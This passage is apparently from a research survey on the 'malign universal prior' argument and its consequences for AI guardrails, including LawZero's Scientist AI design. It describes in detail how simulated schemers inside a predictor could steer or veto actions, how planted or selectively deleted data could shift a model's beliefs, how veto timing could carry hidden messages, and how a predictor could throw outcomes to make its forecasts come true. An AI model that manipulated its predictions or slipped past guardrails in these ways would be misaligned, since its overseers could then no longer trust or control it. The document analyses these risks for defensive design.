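The blogger nostalgebraist raises another objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024). No program can compute the full prior over all programs, so simulators inside a program can't exactly simulate someone who uses that prior. A commenter on the post replied that the simulators need only predict more efficiently than the system they want to influence, and that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. This reply applies to guardrails, because any guardrail that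 could be built would have to use an approximation, and a better algorithm might outdo it.

Christiano considers such a gap a sign of bad design, because a predictor that finds and runs a theory much smarter than itself is wasting its computing power. Partly for this reason, he thinks malign theories of this kind are unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. Kosoy countered that no waste is necessary, because a predictor can reason about what simulators would do without running them.

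### Whether a benign theory can keep up

Cohen also doubts that malign theories are shorter than the true one. A malign theory has to work out the correct predictions until it misleads, and also decide when to depart from them. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he argued that the part that works out the correct predictions should be simpler on its own than the whole, and his best guess was that the true theory has the shorter program.

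Christiano replied that a part can take more bits to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. For instance, a short program might simulate a civilisation that works out a detailed model of a human, and writing that model down directly would take far more bits. If the models are a trillion bits long, he said, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended one to be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. A guardrail would then need an α below about 8 × 10^-31 to keep the true theory in the set.

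Abram Demski also thinks no one has proven that a malign theory must be longer. He argued that if researchers could prove it, a designer could simply use the shortest theory that fits the data.

Cohen's method can work even if his guess is wrong, because it needs only a benign theory whose weight is not too far below that of the malign ones. Demski doubted that even this condition would hold, because no realistic theory gets every detail right. The best benign theory might drop out through bad luck, leaving only malign theories, which could then all be wrong at once.

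His example is a system that learns to imitate a woman named Sally. A benign theory, Ted, happens to include her opinions about flowers, and a malign theory, Jerry, includes her opinions about butter. Butter then unexpectedly becomes important to Sally. Suppose the theories start with equal weight, and Jerry gives each of ten observations about butter a probability of 0.9 while Ted gives it 0.5. Jerry's weight relative to Ted's grows by a factor of about 357, and Ted falls to 0.28 percent of the total. With α at 0.005, Ted leaves the plausible set. Ten similar observations about flowers would return Ted to the set, but Jerry could mislead the system in the meantime.

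Cohen answered that information about butter has no special connection to malignity. There should also be a benign theory that contains information about butter and a malign one that contains information about flowers. Surprises would then favour theories with the relevant information over those without it, leaving benign and malign theories in roughly the same proportion as before.

This is convincing if the system considers every theory. But 20 independent details about Sally allow about a million combinations of right and wrong guesses, so a system that keeps only 100 theories can't keep a benign one for each combination. Cohen acknowledged that a limited search might miss the benign theory needed, and treated this as a problem for further research.

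They also disagreed about long-run behaviour. Demski argued that if no theory on the list is true, the leading theories can keep changing places, and no cut-off is certain to keep a good one. Cohen replied that a real system runs for a finite time. If the best benign theory at the end has substantial weight, its weight is unlikely to have been vanishingly small earlier, because theories rarely recover from that. A low enough α would therefore have kept it in the set throughout. However, the designer has to choose α before knowing how low that theory's weight will fall.

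Even when every benign theory is gone, a harmful action passes only if the remaining theories agree on it. Cohen made the same point about his own method, which malign theories could subvert only if they had the same goal. If Jerry had a malign rival with opposing aims, the rival could block Jerry's preferred action.

### Cole Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who had argued against Christiano, partly reversed his position in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that the prior over all programs was simply good reasoning, so if good reasoning meant taking simulators seriously, people should do so, and there was no attack to worry about.

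Conversations with other researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the prior is defective because it treats the data as the output of some program and does not include the fact that someone is running a predictor on a computer. Under this prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The true theory therefore needs bits to specify that they come from a device on an inhabited planet, which anyone building the system already knows. The malign theory needs few bits for this, because simulators care only about decision-makers. Its extra weight comes from the defect in the prior and is not evidence that we live in a simulation.

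Wyeth compares the resulting inference to an argument for intelligent design, in which it seems unlikely to an observer that they would be a thinking being and not a rock, so they conclude that a creator wanted thinking beings to exist.

Wyeth quotes a bit count by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had replied to Wyeth's earlier scepticism. The count assumes that our universe and the simulators' have the same physical laws but different starting conditions.

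| Part of the program | Theory that we are not in a simulation | Theory that we are in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | The shared laws | The shared laws |
| Starting conditions | Ours | The simulators' |
| Location of the data | Our planet in our universe | One simulation in theirs |

The simulators' technology and plans again add nothing to a program's length. If the two sets of starting conditions and the two locations are about equally hard to describe, the programs are about equally long. If the simulators run a trillion simulations, there are a trillion such programs, whose combined weight far exceeds the true theory's.

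The trillion matters less for a worst-case guardrail than for an ordinary predictor, because theories enter the plausible set individually and many low-weight theories cannot combine to produce a veto. Wyeth notes that a complete malign theory also has to specify when the simulators intervene. If one theory spreads the intervention evenly over a thousand possible moments, its harm probability at each is about 0.001, which is too low for a veto when C is 0.1. If a separate theory names each moment, each theory needs about 10 extra bits. The malign theory avoids both problems only if the simulated universe itself determines the moment.

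Wyeth still has many reservations. The simulators' universe must be simple but produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with other simulators. People in the target universe must be able to reason about the simulators. Even if all this holds, Wyeth expects that the malign theory would not be drastically more probable than its rivals and would lose weight over time. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

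This is more reassuring for an ordinary predictor than for a guardrail, because a theory that is not drastically more probable than the true one can still have far more weight than a veto requires.

Malign theories are expected to lose weight over time, but that may not help a guardrail either. Wyeth argues that moments both important enough to attract simulators and simple enough to describe eventually become rare, so the system learns that nobody is intervening. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued more generally in the comments under Xu's post that, given enough data, a system using this prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so a malign theory can't keep its influence indefinitely. But he added that this guarantee fails when the system's output affects what it observes next.

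A guardrail's output does affect what it observes, since vetoing an action prevents the feedback it would have brought. Christiano replied to Wentworth that the harmful predictions of malign theories can be limited to such cases, where a decision is important and the system gets no feedback on it.

### Does the argument depend on this prior?

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the malign-prior argument depends little on the part about Solomonoff's prior, which a more general argument can replace.

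Wei Dai gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on program lengths. Suppose a civilisation runs a trillion copies of an important decision-maker's situation, and the decision-maker can't distinguish the copies from the original. If they give the original and each copy equal weight, they should conclude that they are almost certainly in a copy, and that what happens next depends on whoever runs it. This argument requires a reason to believe that the copies exist and outnumber the original.

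Kosoy reached a similar conclusion in her review of Xu's post. She thinks the attack requires only three things: a preference for simple explanations, theories that directly describe the system's observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators in other universes would want. She illustrated this with a being that wakes in a magic circle, surrounded by wizards who ask for its help. Simple physical laws explain the wizards' world well, but not why the being finds itself in the circle rather than in a milkmaid's body. Simulators who wanted to influence the being would explain that, so the being ends up serving them.

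If Kosoy is right, the problem could affect neural networks too, since they also tend to favour simple explanations. A commenter replied that humans rarely act on such reasoning, and that vivid attachments to family would outweigh any abstract argument about simulators. The commenter suggested building an AI that halts for guidance when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that halted at every small conflict would always be halted, and that one that tolerated small conflicts would follow the malign theories, which she expects to have astronomically more weight. A guardrail's designer faces the same choice when setting α.

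### Refusing to give in

Some researchers think the mistake lies in how the system makes decisions. A commenter under Wyeth's post argued that simulators will try to influence an agent only if it would respond. An agent that reliably ignores them removes their motive, so it can expect nobody to be simulating it for this purpose. Xu describes a similar effect between civilisations. If everyone refuses to use the prior for important decisions because it is malign, nobody gains by manipulating it. This protection fails if some civilisation doesn't notice the danger and uses the prior anyway.

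Another commenter objected that an agent with a malign prior simply has beliefs about what its actions will do, so it doesn't see a threat it can refuse. It needs those beliefs to choose an action, and any suspicion that they are adversarial would come from the same prior.

This objection is hard to answer in the case of a guardrail. The worst-case rule responds to every alarm from a plausible theory, so it can't follow a policy of ignoring some alarms. The designer would have to add a way to recognise simulators' theories, because weights and harm probabilities alone don't identify them.

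In his version of the decision-theoretic approach, Christiano suggested that an agent should care about the consequences of its choices, not about which program best explains its experiences. The agent then doesn't need to identify the culprit. Even if most copies of the agent are in short-lived simulations, their choices may affect little that it values, so it can act as though it were the original. A guardrail could perhaps discount harm that occurs only inside a simulation. But if each theory has its own interpretation of harm, a malign theory can describe the harm as happening to real people in the outer universe.

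### Changing the prior

If malign theories gain their advantage from bridge rules that the prior penalizes only slightly, one remedy is to reduce the penalty on the true theory's bridge rule too. Kosoy proposed a prior with two stages. The first draws a program in the usual way, to represent physics. The second draws a simple machine, with a random number of internal states and random connections between them, that turns the program's output into observations. The number of states is large on average, so even a complicated bridge rule incurs little penalty if it takes little computation, and simulators gain little by shortening it.

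Christiano had considered something similar and saw a possible loophole. A program could describe a giant universe that performs every computation, and the lightly penalized bridge rule could then select the wanted one. Kosoy replied that this selection would be heavily penalized. If the machine typically has m states, the probability of getting n particular connections by chance is roughly m^-n, which is far below 2^-n when m is large. With m at 1,000 and n at 100, that is 10^-300, compared with about 10^-30 for writing the same 100 bits in the program.

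Christiano was more broadly concerned that a prior can be wrong in many ways. It may rest on an arbitrary choice of programming language or give too little weight to decisions that matter. He feared that unless the designer gets everything right, there will be "a gap that an attacker can exploit". Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because a prior biased towards a certain kind of universe favours simulators from that kind of universe. These simulators would tend to share the bias and aim at similar universes, which would make them worse at predicting ours.

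Christiano preferred to make the system at least as perceptive as the simulators. If simulators can work out that certain decisions deserve special attention, the system should work that out too and adjust its own weights. Neither of them had a complete design.

Kosoy later developed a framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose theories describe the physical world directly and need no bridge rules. She says that the framework removes the astronomical advantage of malign theories but doesn't eliminate the theories themselves. Christiano doubted that this was enough. He said that methods that wait for theories to agree stop working when malign theories hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight, so the benign theory can be at most about 30 bits behind the malign ones.

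Such repairs are better at keeping the true theory in a guardrail's plausible set than at stopping malign theories from vetoing actions. Suppose a malign theory starts out 40 bits shorter than the true one, and a new prior makes it 40 bits longer. With α at 0.005, the change restores the true theory to the plausible set and removes the malign one. But with the much smaller α that the proofs require for a 100-bit true program, the malign theory stays in the set and can still veto actions.

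Xu discusses two other changes. A designer could choose the programming language at random, using precise historical data that simulators would need a lot of resources to reproduce. Simulators would then lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by specialising in one version of the prior, unless they could reproduce the history or coordinate with each other. A designer could also penalise programs that run for a long time, which would make theories less probable if they require a civilisation to evolve first. But a commenter under Wyeth's post noted that our own universe takes an extremely large amount of computation to simulate. A strict time limit may therefore exclude the true theory, in which case the guarantee about harm would no longer hold.

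### Penalising complexity more heavily

*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, a LessWrong post, examines a change to the prior intended specifically for a guardrail that predicts risks in other systems' plans. If every malign theory consists of an accurate world model plus a goal that takes only one more bit to specify, the malign theory has half the accurate one's weight under the usual prior, which halves a theory's weight for each bit. If each bit instead divided the weight by 256, the malign theory would have 1/256 of the accurate one's weight.

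The general formula makes a program's prior weight proportional to

2^(−L/T)

where L is its length in bits and T is called the temperature. The usual prior has T = 1, and dividing by 256 per bit corresponds to T = 1/8.

The post argues against using it. At T = 1, it makes no difference whether an irrelevant final bit counts as part of a program, because the two longer versions each have half the original's weight and together have the same weight. If each bit divides the weight by four, the two versions together have only half the original's weight, so a theory's weight depends on an arbitrary convention about where programs end.

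A low temperature also distorts estimates of risk. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. The shorter one has 95 percent of the weight and predicts no harm, while the other has 5 percent and predicts certain harm, so the average risk is 5 percent. Halving the temperature squares the ratio of their weights, which reduces the estimated risk to about 0.3 percent even though neither theory's prediction has changed. The author points out that a guardrail needs to be wrong about only one important fact to fail catastrophically.

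With α fixed at 0.005, dividing a theory's weight by 256 for each bit of its length would remove a malign theory one bit longer than the true one. It would also remove the true theory if a mistaken theory fitted equally well and was one bit shorter.

If α is set as the proofs require, lowering the temperature has almost no effect. For a true program of 100 bits at T = 1/8, the true theory's prior weight falls from about 2^-100 to about 2^-800, and α must fall with it. A rival that is k bits longer has a relative weight of 2^(−8k), so it stays in the set if k is at most about 100, compared with about 104 at the usual temperature. Rescaling the prior so that the weights add up to one lowers the limit further, but only by about the length of the shortest program.

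### What simulators would gain by blocking actions

Simulators who control a predictor's output can try to make it recommend what they want, but in a worst-case guardrail they can only block actions. None of the works above directly addresses whether blocking would be worth the simulators' effort, though several describe agents that simulators influence through predicted harm.

Wyeth mentions that people who suspect they are in a simulation might avoid whatever they think the simulators would punish. Kosoy gives an extreme example in which someone becomes convinced that if they stab their family, the simulators will send the family to heaven, and otherwise to hell. A commenter under Wyeth's post described the problem without mentioning simulators, as an agent's world model suddenly predicting disaster for most of the available actions. In all these cases, the simulators get what they want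 by making the alternatives look terrible, which is how steering works in a guardrail.

Xu suggests that simulators would especially want to influence which program people write and run next, since that program might serve the simulators' values. If a guardrail checked 1,000 candidate programs, a malign theory could veto 999 of them and leave the one the simulators prefer. The agent would still have to propose that program, and the true theory would have to allow it.

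Xu considers the objection that simulators with different aims might cancel out each other's influence. In a worst-case guardrail, their vetoes accumulate instead. If two simulators each block everything except their own preferred action, and those actions differ, the guardrail rejects everything and the system uses its fallback. Neither simulator has steered the system to its preferred action, though one that wanted a delay would be satisfied.

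Xu answers the cancellation objection by suggesting that 100 competing civilisations could each act with a 1 percent chance. If they did so independently, exactly one would act about 37 percent of the time, and it could steer without interference. None would act in another 37 percent of cases, and two or more would act in the remaining 26 percent. Christiano expects simulators to bargain with each other, which would avoid even the cases where two or more act at once.

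Malign theories could also use vetoes to send a message. Demski worried that a malign theory could communicate through the timing of requests for help. Cohen replied that in his system, such a theory can force only one request, because the mentor's answer then eliminates the theory. Choosing one moment out of about a million conveys only 20 bits, and he doubted that anyone could do anything dangerous with so little information. Demski thought a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel. Cohen's limit of one request depends on the mentor's answer, so it doesn't apply to a guardrail without a mentor.

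Simulators would probably gain less from vetoes than from controlling a predictor's output. If so, they would devote less of their effort to predicting what guardrails observe, and their theories would lose some of the 30 to 40 bits that Xu attributes to specialisation, though nobody has estimated how many.

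## Design arguments: comparing action with abstention and vetting the evidence

A designer can try to limit malign theories without first settling how probable they are. One option is to have the guardrail count a predicted disaster against an action only if doing nothing would avoid it. Another is to control the evidence that gives theories their weight.

The Scientist AI design compares action with abstention and vets the evidence. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025, is still developing it to monitor other AI systems. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes public funding for the next phase of the work.

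The design centres on a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues want it to approximate the Bayesian posterior. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. Its harm estimates are therefore averages over theories.

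### Releasing an answer or withholding it

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event twice: once if the system releases the answer, and once if it withholds it. Suppose a query asks for the probability of y given x, and the answer is q. The definition of the excess risk is

Δ = [logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y|x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y|x) = no prediction))]₊

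Q stands for the predictor's estimates and Q̃ for what the system releases. H is the harmful event, which the designer specifies, and c is the context of use. The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The "do" marks an intervention, so the predictor has to estimate what would follow if the system set its output to that value. The plus sign replaces negative results with zero.

The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a margin in log-odds that is unrelated to the plausibility cut-off α. With a margin of 1, a release may multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7.

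In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55 percent chance of working, but it also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction. If the chance of the same harm were 1 percent without the release, the excess in natural log-odds would be about 3.7.

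This guardrail compares two averages over theories, whereas a worst-case guardrail uses a plausible set and a fixed harm threshold. Intervening on the output changes what happens next but not how probable each theory is, so each theory has the same weight in both averages. Even a true theory gets only 2 percent of the weight in each average if its probability is 2 percent.

The comparison helps when the fallback is dangerous. In the self-driving car example, the true probability of harm was 0.002 for braking and 0.3 for handing control to an inattentive passenger. Suppose a malign theory with 2 percent of the weight predicts certain harm from braking and none from the handover. The weighted average probability of harm is then about 0.022 for braking and 0.294 for the handover, so braking has no excess risk and the guardrail allows it. A worst-case guardrail with that theory in its plausible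 set would have blocked braking.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their rule handles such emergencies. They assume that withholding is the conservative option, but acknowledge that the margin needs separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky. An agent would also need a conservative default action.

### How a malign theory can distort the comparison

Suppose the true theory assigns a harm probability of 0.05 to an action and 0.001 to abstaining, and the margin is 1. If the true theory has all the weight, the excess is about 4.0, so the guardrail blocks the action.

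A theory that predicts certain disaster whatever the system does could block everything under a worst-case rule. It can't do that here, because it raises the average harm probability for both acting and abstaining. But it also obscures part of the difference between them. If the theory has 4 percent of the weight, the averages become 0.088 for acting and 0.041 for abstaining, the excess falls to about 0.8, and the guardrail allows the harmful action.

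A theory that predicts disaster only from abstaining reduces the excess even more. If it has the same 4 percent of the weight and agrees with the true theory about acting, the average is 0.05 for acting and 0.041 for abstaining, and the excess is about 0.2. About 1.8 percent of the weight would be enough to get the action through. Without a malign theory, an averaging guardrail with a fixed threshold of 0.0027 would be equally strict about this action. A malign theory would need about 95 percent of the weight to get the action past that guardrail, even if it predicted no harm at all.

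Under this rule, a malign theory with little weight can cause an action to be approved even if the true theory alone would rule it out. A worst-case guardrail prevents this as long as the true theory is in the plausible set.

The mistake is in the weight given to the malign theory, not in the arithmetic. If there really were a 4 percent chance that abstaining would be disastrous, acting would be about as safe as abstaining. Experience may not correct the weight, because once the system acts, nobody observes what abstaining would have done. Bengio and colleagues also train each predictor on a fixed dataset and add later observations only when they train a new one, so a theory whose predictions fail during deployment mostly keeps its weight until then.

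Malign theories can still block actions by predicting disaster only from acting. If acting and abstaining both have a true harm probability of 0.001, a theory that predicts acting will certainly cause harm needs about 0.17 percent of the weight to block the action. If both probabilities are one in a million, it needs about 0.00017 percent. The design limits this by clipping probabilities to a fixed range before taking log-odds. With a floor of 0.001, the weight needed in the one-in-a-million case would rise to about 0.27 percent, which is still less than a theory would need to block the action under a worst-case guardrail with a plausibility cut-off of 0.005.

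One malign theory can do both at once. Suppose a warehouse robot can take the main aisle, use the loading bay or stand still. The true theory has 90 percent of the weight and a malign theory has 10 percent.

| Option | Harm, true theory | Harm, malign theory | Average | Excess over standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.031 | – |
| Main aisle | 0.001 | 1 | 0.101 | 1.26 |
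| Loading bay | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.39 |

With a margin of 1, the guardrail blocks the main aisle, which is as safe as standing still, but allows the loading bay, which is fifty times as dangerous. Under a worst-case rule, the same malign theory could block the main aisle, but the true theory would block the loading bay if C were below 0.05.

### Comparing theory by theory

A designer could combine the comparison with the worst-case rule. The guardrail would calculate the excess separately for each theory in the plausible set and reject the action if any excess reached the margin. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this combination.

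The table uses a harmful action (0.05 against 0.001 for abstaining) and a harmless one (0.001 either way). The added theory has 4 percent of the weight and agrees with the true theory except where it predicts disaster with certainty. Both theories are in the plausible set, and the margin is 1.

| Action | Added theory predicts disaster from | Excess of the averages | Averaged comparison | Theory-by-theory comparison |
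|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Neither option | 4.0 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Harmful | Both options | 0.8 | Allows | Blocks |
| Harmful | Abstaining only | 0.2 | Allows | Blocks |
| Harmless | Both options | 0 | Allows | Allows |
| Harmless | Acting only | 3.8 | Blocks | Blocks |

The theory-by-theory rule restores monotonicity, so adding a theory can't allow an action that fails under the true theory unless it pushes the true theory out of the plausible set. The proof of the worst-case harm bound also still applies, so every approved action has a true excess below the margin while the true theory is in the set. This limits only the extra harm of acting. If abstaining has a true harm probability of 0.3, an action with a harm probability of up to about 0.54 can pass.

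The rule removes the veto of any theory that predicts disaster whether or not the agent acts, but a theory that predicts disaster only from acting keeps its veto. The superstition about the valve keeps its veto because it predicts no disaster if the valve stays shut. A malign theory could keep its veto in the same way.

In the car example, the theory that predicts harm from braking but not from the handover would again force the car to hand over control. The averaged comparison prevents this because it includes the true theory's large weight, but for the same reason it lets a malign theory weaken a warning. The theory-by-theory rule prevents that weakening but allows the forced handover, so it is better suited to systems that can abstain safely.

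Where abstaining is safe, the rule also gives a malign theory less room to steer. In the earlier four-route example, the malign theory steered the robot to the loading bay, at nine times the risk of the main aisle. If standing still has a harm probability of 0.001 and the margin is 1, the true theory blocks the loading bay. A malign theory can then steer the robot only among the other three routes, and at most double its risk. A fixed threshold of 0.0027 would have the same effect.

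Using log-odds is a separate choice. A theory that puts the probability of harm at three in a million for acting and one in a million for abstaining has an excess of 1.1 in log-odds, so it could block the action over a trivial risk unless clipping removed the difference. Subtracting the probabilities instead would avoid this. It would also make the averaged comparison less sensitive to a theory that predicts disaster either way, which would lower the harmful action's excess only from 0.049 to 0.047. But a theory that predicts disaster only from abstaining would still lower it to 0.009.

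### Separating claims from facts

Both kinds of comparison depend on which theories have weight, and planted evidence can change that. In the Scientist AI design, contextualization is meant to make planting harder by sorting the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place, without implying that the source was right.

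The system has to treat the truth of every claim that someone has made as a separate, unobserved variable. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim. After contextualization, the same text is evidence about the people who wrote it.

A calculation shows how this can weaken planted evidence. Suppose ten posts all state that a chemical is harmless, and an honest source would say so with probability 0.9 if the chemical were harmless and 0.6 if it were not. A system that treats the posts as independent and honest multiplies the odds that the chemical is harmless by about 58. If the system assigns a 10 percent prior probability that a single campaign wrote all the posts regardless of the truth, the factor is only about 3.9. With a hundred unanimous posts,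 the factor falls to almost 1, because that many honest sources would rarely all agree.

The protection is weaker when someone tampers with measurements, because those enter the dataset as facts. If a saboteur edits a sensor log or covers a camera, the system may treat the false reading as a real observation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't rule out attacks on the contextualizer or attacks that systematically alter the training data. They specify what contextualization has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

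Contextualization also doesn't stop an attacker who deletes or duplicates genuine records, because every remaining record is true. The mathematical framework includes variables that represent which statements enter the dataset, so the system could in principle infer that the selection was biased. But the safety argument leaves out adversarial selection. Bengio and colleagues believe it would be difficult to choose data that gives the posterior a particular harmful effect. The attacks by Naveiro and colleagues are a reason to doubt this, although they targeted much simpler models.

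None of this affects simulated schemers. A program that simulates our universe can reproduce the record "someone claimed x" just as it can reproduce x, so it fits contextualized data as well as it fits raw text.

One further requirement does restrict what theories may predict. Every causal mechanism that a theory uses for the future must be one it already uses for the past. This excludes a theory whose laws change without explanation on day 1,000, but allows one with a single permanent mechanism that takes the date, or the position of an unopened valve, as an input. The data may never have tested what that mechanism does in a new situation.

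Another argument is that theories with a hidden meaning for a word such as "harm" should lose weight. A single meaning has to fit the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions across the whole dataset, and Bengio and colleagues expect a deviant meaning to need a longer description. The lost weight matters more for an averaged comparison than for a worst-case rule, because the proofs require a plausibility cut-off so low that it could still admit the longer theory.

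### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can influence the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game to make the prediction come true. A predictor might learn to do the same if training rewarded it for what happened after it released its answers.

The Scientist AI design therefore requires consequence-invariant training, meaning that the training process may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, and the guardrail depends on those forecasts.

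Fornasiere and colleagues describe training questions of the form "If you were to output q, what would be the probability of this event?" They consider answering such questions accurately an open problem. The guardrail relies on two of these answers for each decision, one for releasing the output and one for withholding it.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. If two futures share the same past and are equally probable under the prior, swapping them throughout must not change how the training process treats a predictor, apart from the swap itself.

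Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor's stated probability of an upward move becomes the actual probability, as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A manipulative predictor could push the number towards 10 by giving high probabilities below 10 and low ones above it. A predictor with the required left-right symmetry can't do this, because if it pushes the number up at 5, it must push it down equally at −5. It could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

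The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that fitting a model to past data isn't enough to avoid manipulation. According to a reply's paraphrase, the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (a system that selects its outputs for their effects), because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. Bengio and colleagues answer that training does not favour a predictor whose outputs have a particular effect, and that a harmful one would have to arise by accident and keep making coordinated errors.

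That answer concerns the network that training produces, but a malign theory can be part of the posterior that the network is supposed to approximate. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself is consequence-invariant. The proof uses only the prior's symmetry and the fixed dataset, so it applies no matter which theories have weight. A posterior that gives 4 percent of its weight to a program full of scheming simulators is still consequence-invariant, because the simulators choose predictions for their effects inside the theory, where a rule about training doesn't apply.

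### Inspecting the theory behind a veto

Weights and harm probabilities alone aren't enough to distinguish a true warning from a malign one, as the case with exchanged labels showed. An explanation could supply the missing information.

The Scientist AI design includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes a small set of statements that may help explain the answer to a query. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can average the answers that follow from several such sets. People can read the statements.

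If an explanation for a rejected action included "opening this valve causes an explosion", an engineer could check the valve. If the explanation referred to simulators in another universe, a reviewer might overrule the veto. Bengio and colleagues expect that a hidden agent would appear in such explanations if the system could describe it in words. They also expect training to penalise a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities of the statements have to be consistent with each other.

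A reviewer may need to read many explanations to find the relevant theory. If each explanation draws on a theory with probability proportional to its weight, a reviewer needs about 74 explanations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a theory with 4 percent of the weight, and about 600 for one with 0.5 percent. A theory near the tiny cut-offs that the proofs require would practically never appear. A worst-case or theory-by-theory guardrail could avoid this search by directly reporting the theory that caused the rejection, which it has already identified.

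Inspection also helps less with a malign theory that lets an action through, because no rejection prompts a review. A designer could have people examine approvals where the predicted harm of abstaining was unusually high. This would catch the theory that predicts disaster only from abstaining.

The explanation may be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have beliefs it can't express as statements, and they claim to solve only part of the problem of extracting a model's knowledge. A malign theory might also produce a few true statements about a chemical plant that don't show how the theory would behave elsewhere.

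### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. A_safe applies to the whole period of use, while the guardrail's margin applies to each answer.

Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

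probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the share within a band. After training, the share in each band therefore can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't exceed it either. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

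It is difficult to show that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues consider a chatbot that could cause severe mental harm only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^-20,000 would make all of them. They offer this as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence and nobody can compute the two numbers directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

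This reasoning is much less reassuring if the posterior contains a malign theory. That single theory can shift all 10,000 judgements in the same direction, so the errors no longer have to coincide by chance. Training rewards agreement with the posterior, so it then moves the predictor towards those errors.

The theorem wouldn't classify the result as dangerous, because it also uses the posterior to measure harm. In the case where a malign theory predicts disaster from abstaining, the excess is 0.2 under the posterior, but the true excess is 4.0. If A_safe is 1 and this is the only decision, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly counts as safe. The theorem does cover a predictor that departs from the posterior by giving a malign theory more weight.

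Bengio and colleagues list the safety of the posterior behind the guardrail as a separate assumption. They point out that checking each answer doesn't guarantee it, because many small increases in risk can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects simply added, a harm probability of 0.001 would rise to about 0.96. Keeping the total increase in log-odds below 1 would require a margin of about 0.01 per answer. A malign theory that predicts certain harm from a harmless release could then block it with only about 0.001 percent of the posterior weight, if the true probability of harm is 0.001 whether or not the answer is released.

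They argue that a posterior containing models of malicious agents needn't be malicious itself, since it has no goal for its own outputs. If a malicious agent became the dominant explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking for explanations. The guardrail would also become more cautious, because a theory that correctly describes a malicious agent should assign a high probability to the harm the agent causes.

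This is a reasonable answer for a malicious agent whose harm depends on what the system releases. If the agent would cause the harm anyway, comparing with abstention makes the guardrail less cautious. With 90 percent of the weight on a theory that predicts certain disaster either way, the harmful action's excess falls from 4.0 to about 0.06. The answer also assumes that the theory predicts the agent's harm accurately. In Christiano's argument, the agents control the theory's predictions, so they can make the harmful action look safe. Less than 2 percent of the weight on a malign theory was enough to get a harmful action approved.

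LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) similarly limits its safety case to the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, leaving out deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes connecting Scientist AI to independent verification and operational controls across the wider system. Independent checks could help against a malign posterior if they used evidence or assumptions that the predictor didn't use. A second predictor trained on the same data with the same prior would approximate the same posterior, including its malign theories.

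## Simulations and tests of learned guardrails

The arguments so far rest on proofs and hypothetical cases. Bengio and colleagues also simulated the worst-case rule in what Bengio calls a toy setting, small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. Other researchers have tested learned safeguards, which are neural networks that screen requests to a language model or its answers. They measured how easily an adversary can trigger false alarms.

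### The exploding bandit

In machine learning, a bandit is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like the arms of a slot machine. Bengio and colleagues gave their agent ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. Each feature adds either one unit or nothing to the arm's average reward. These values are also set at random, but the agent can't see them. An arm's rewards vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

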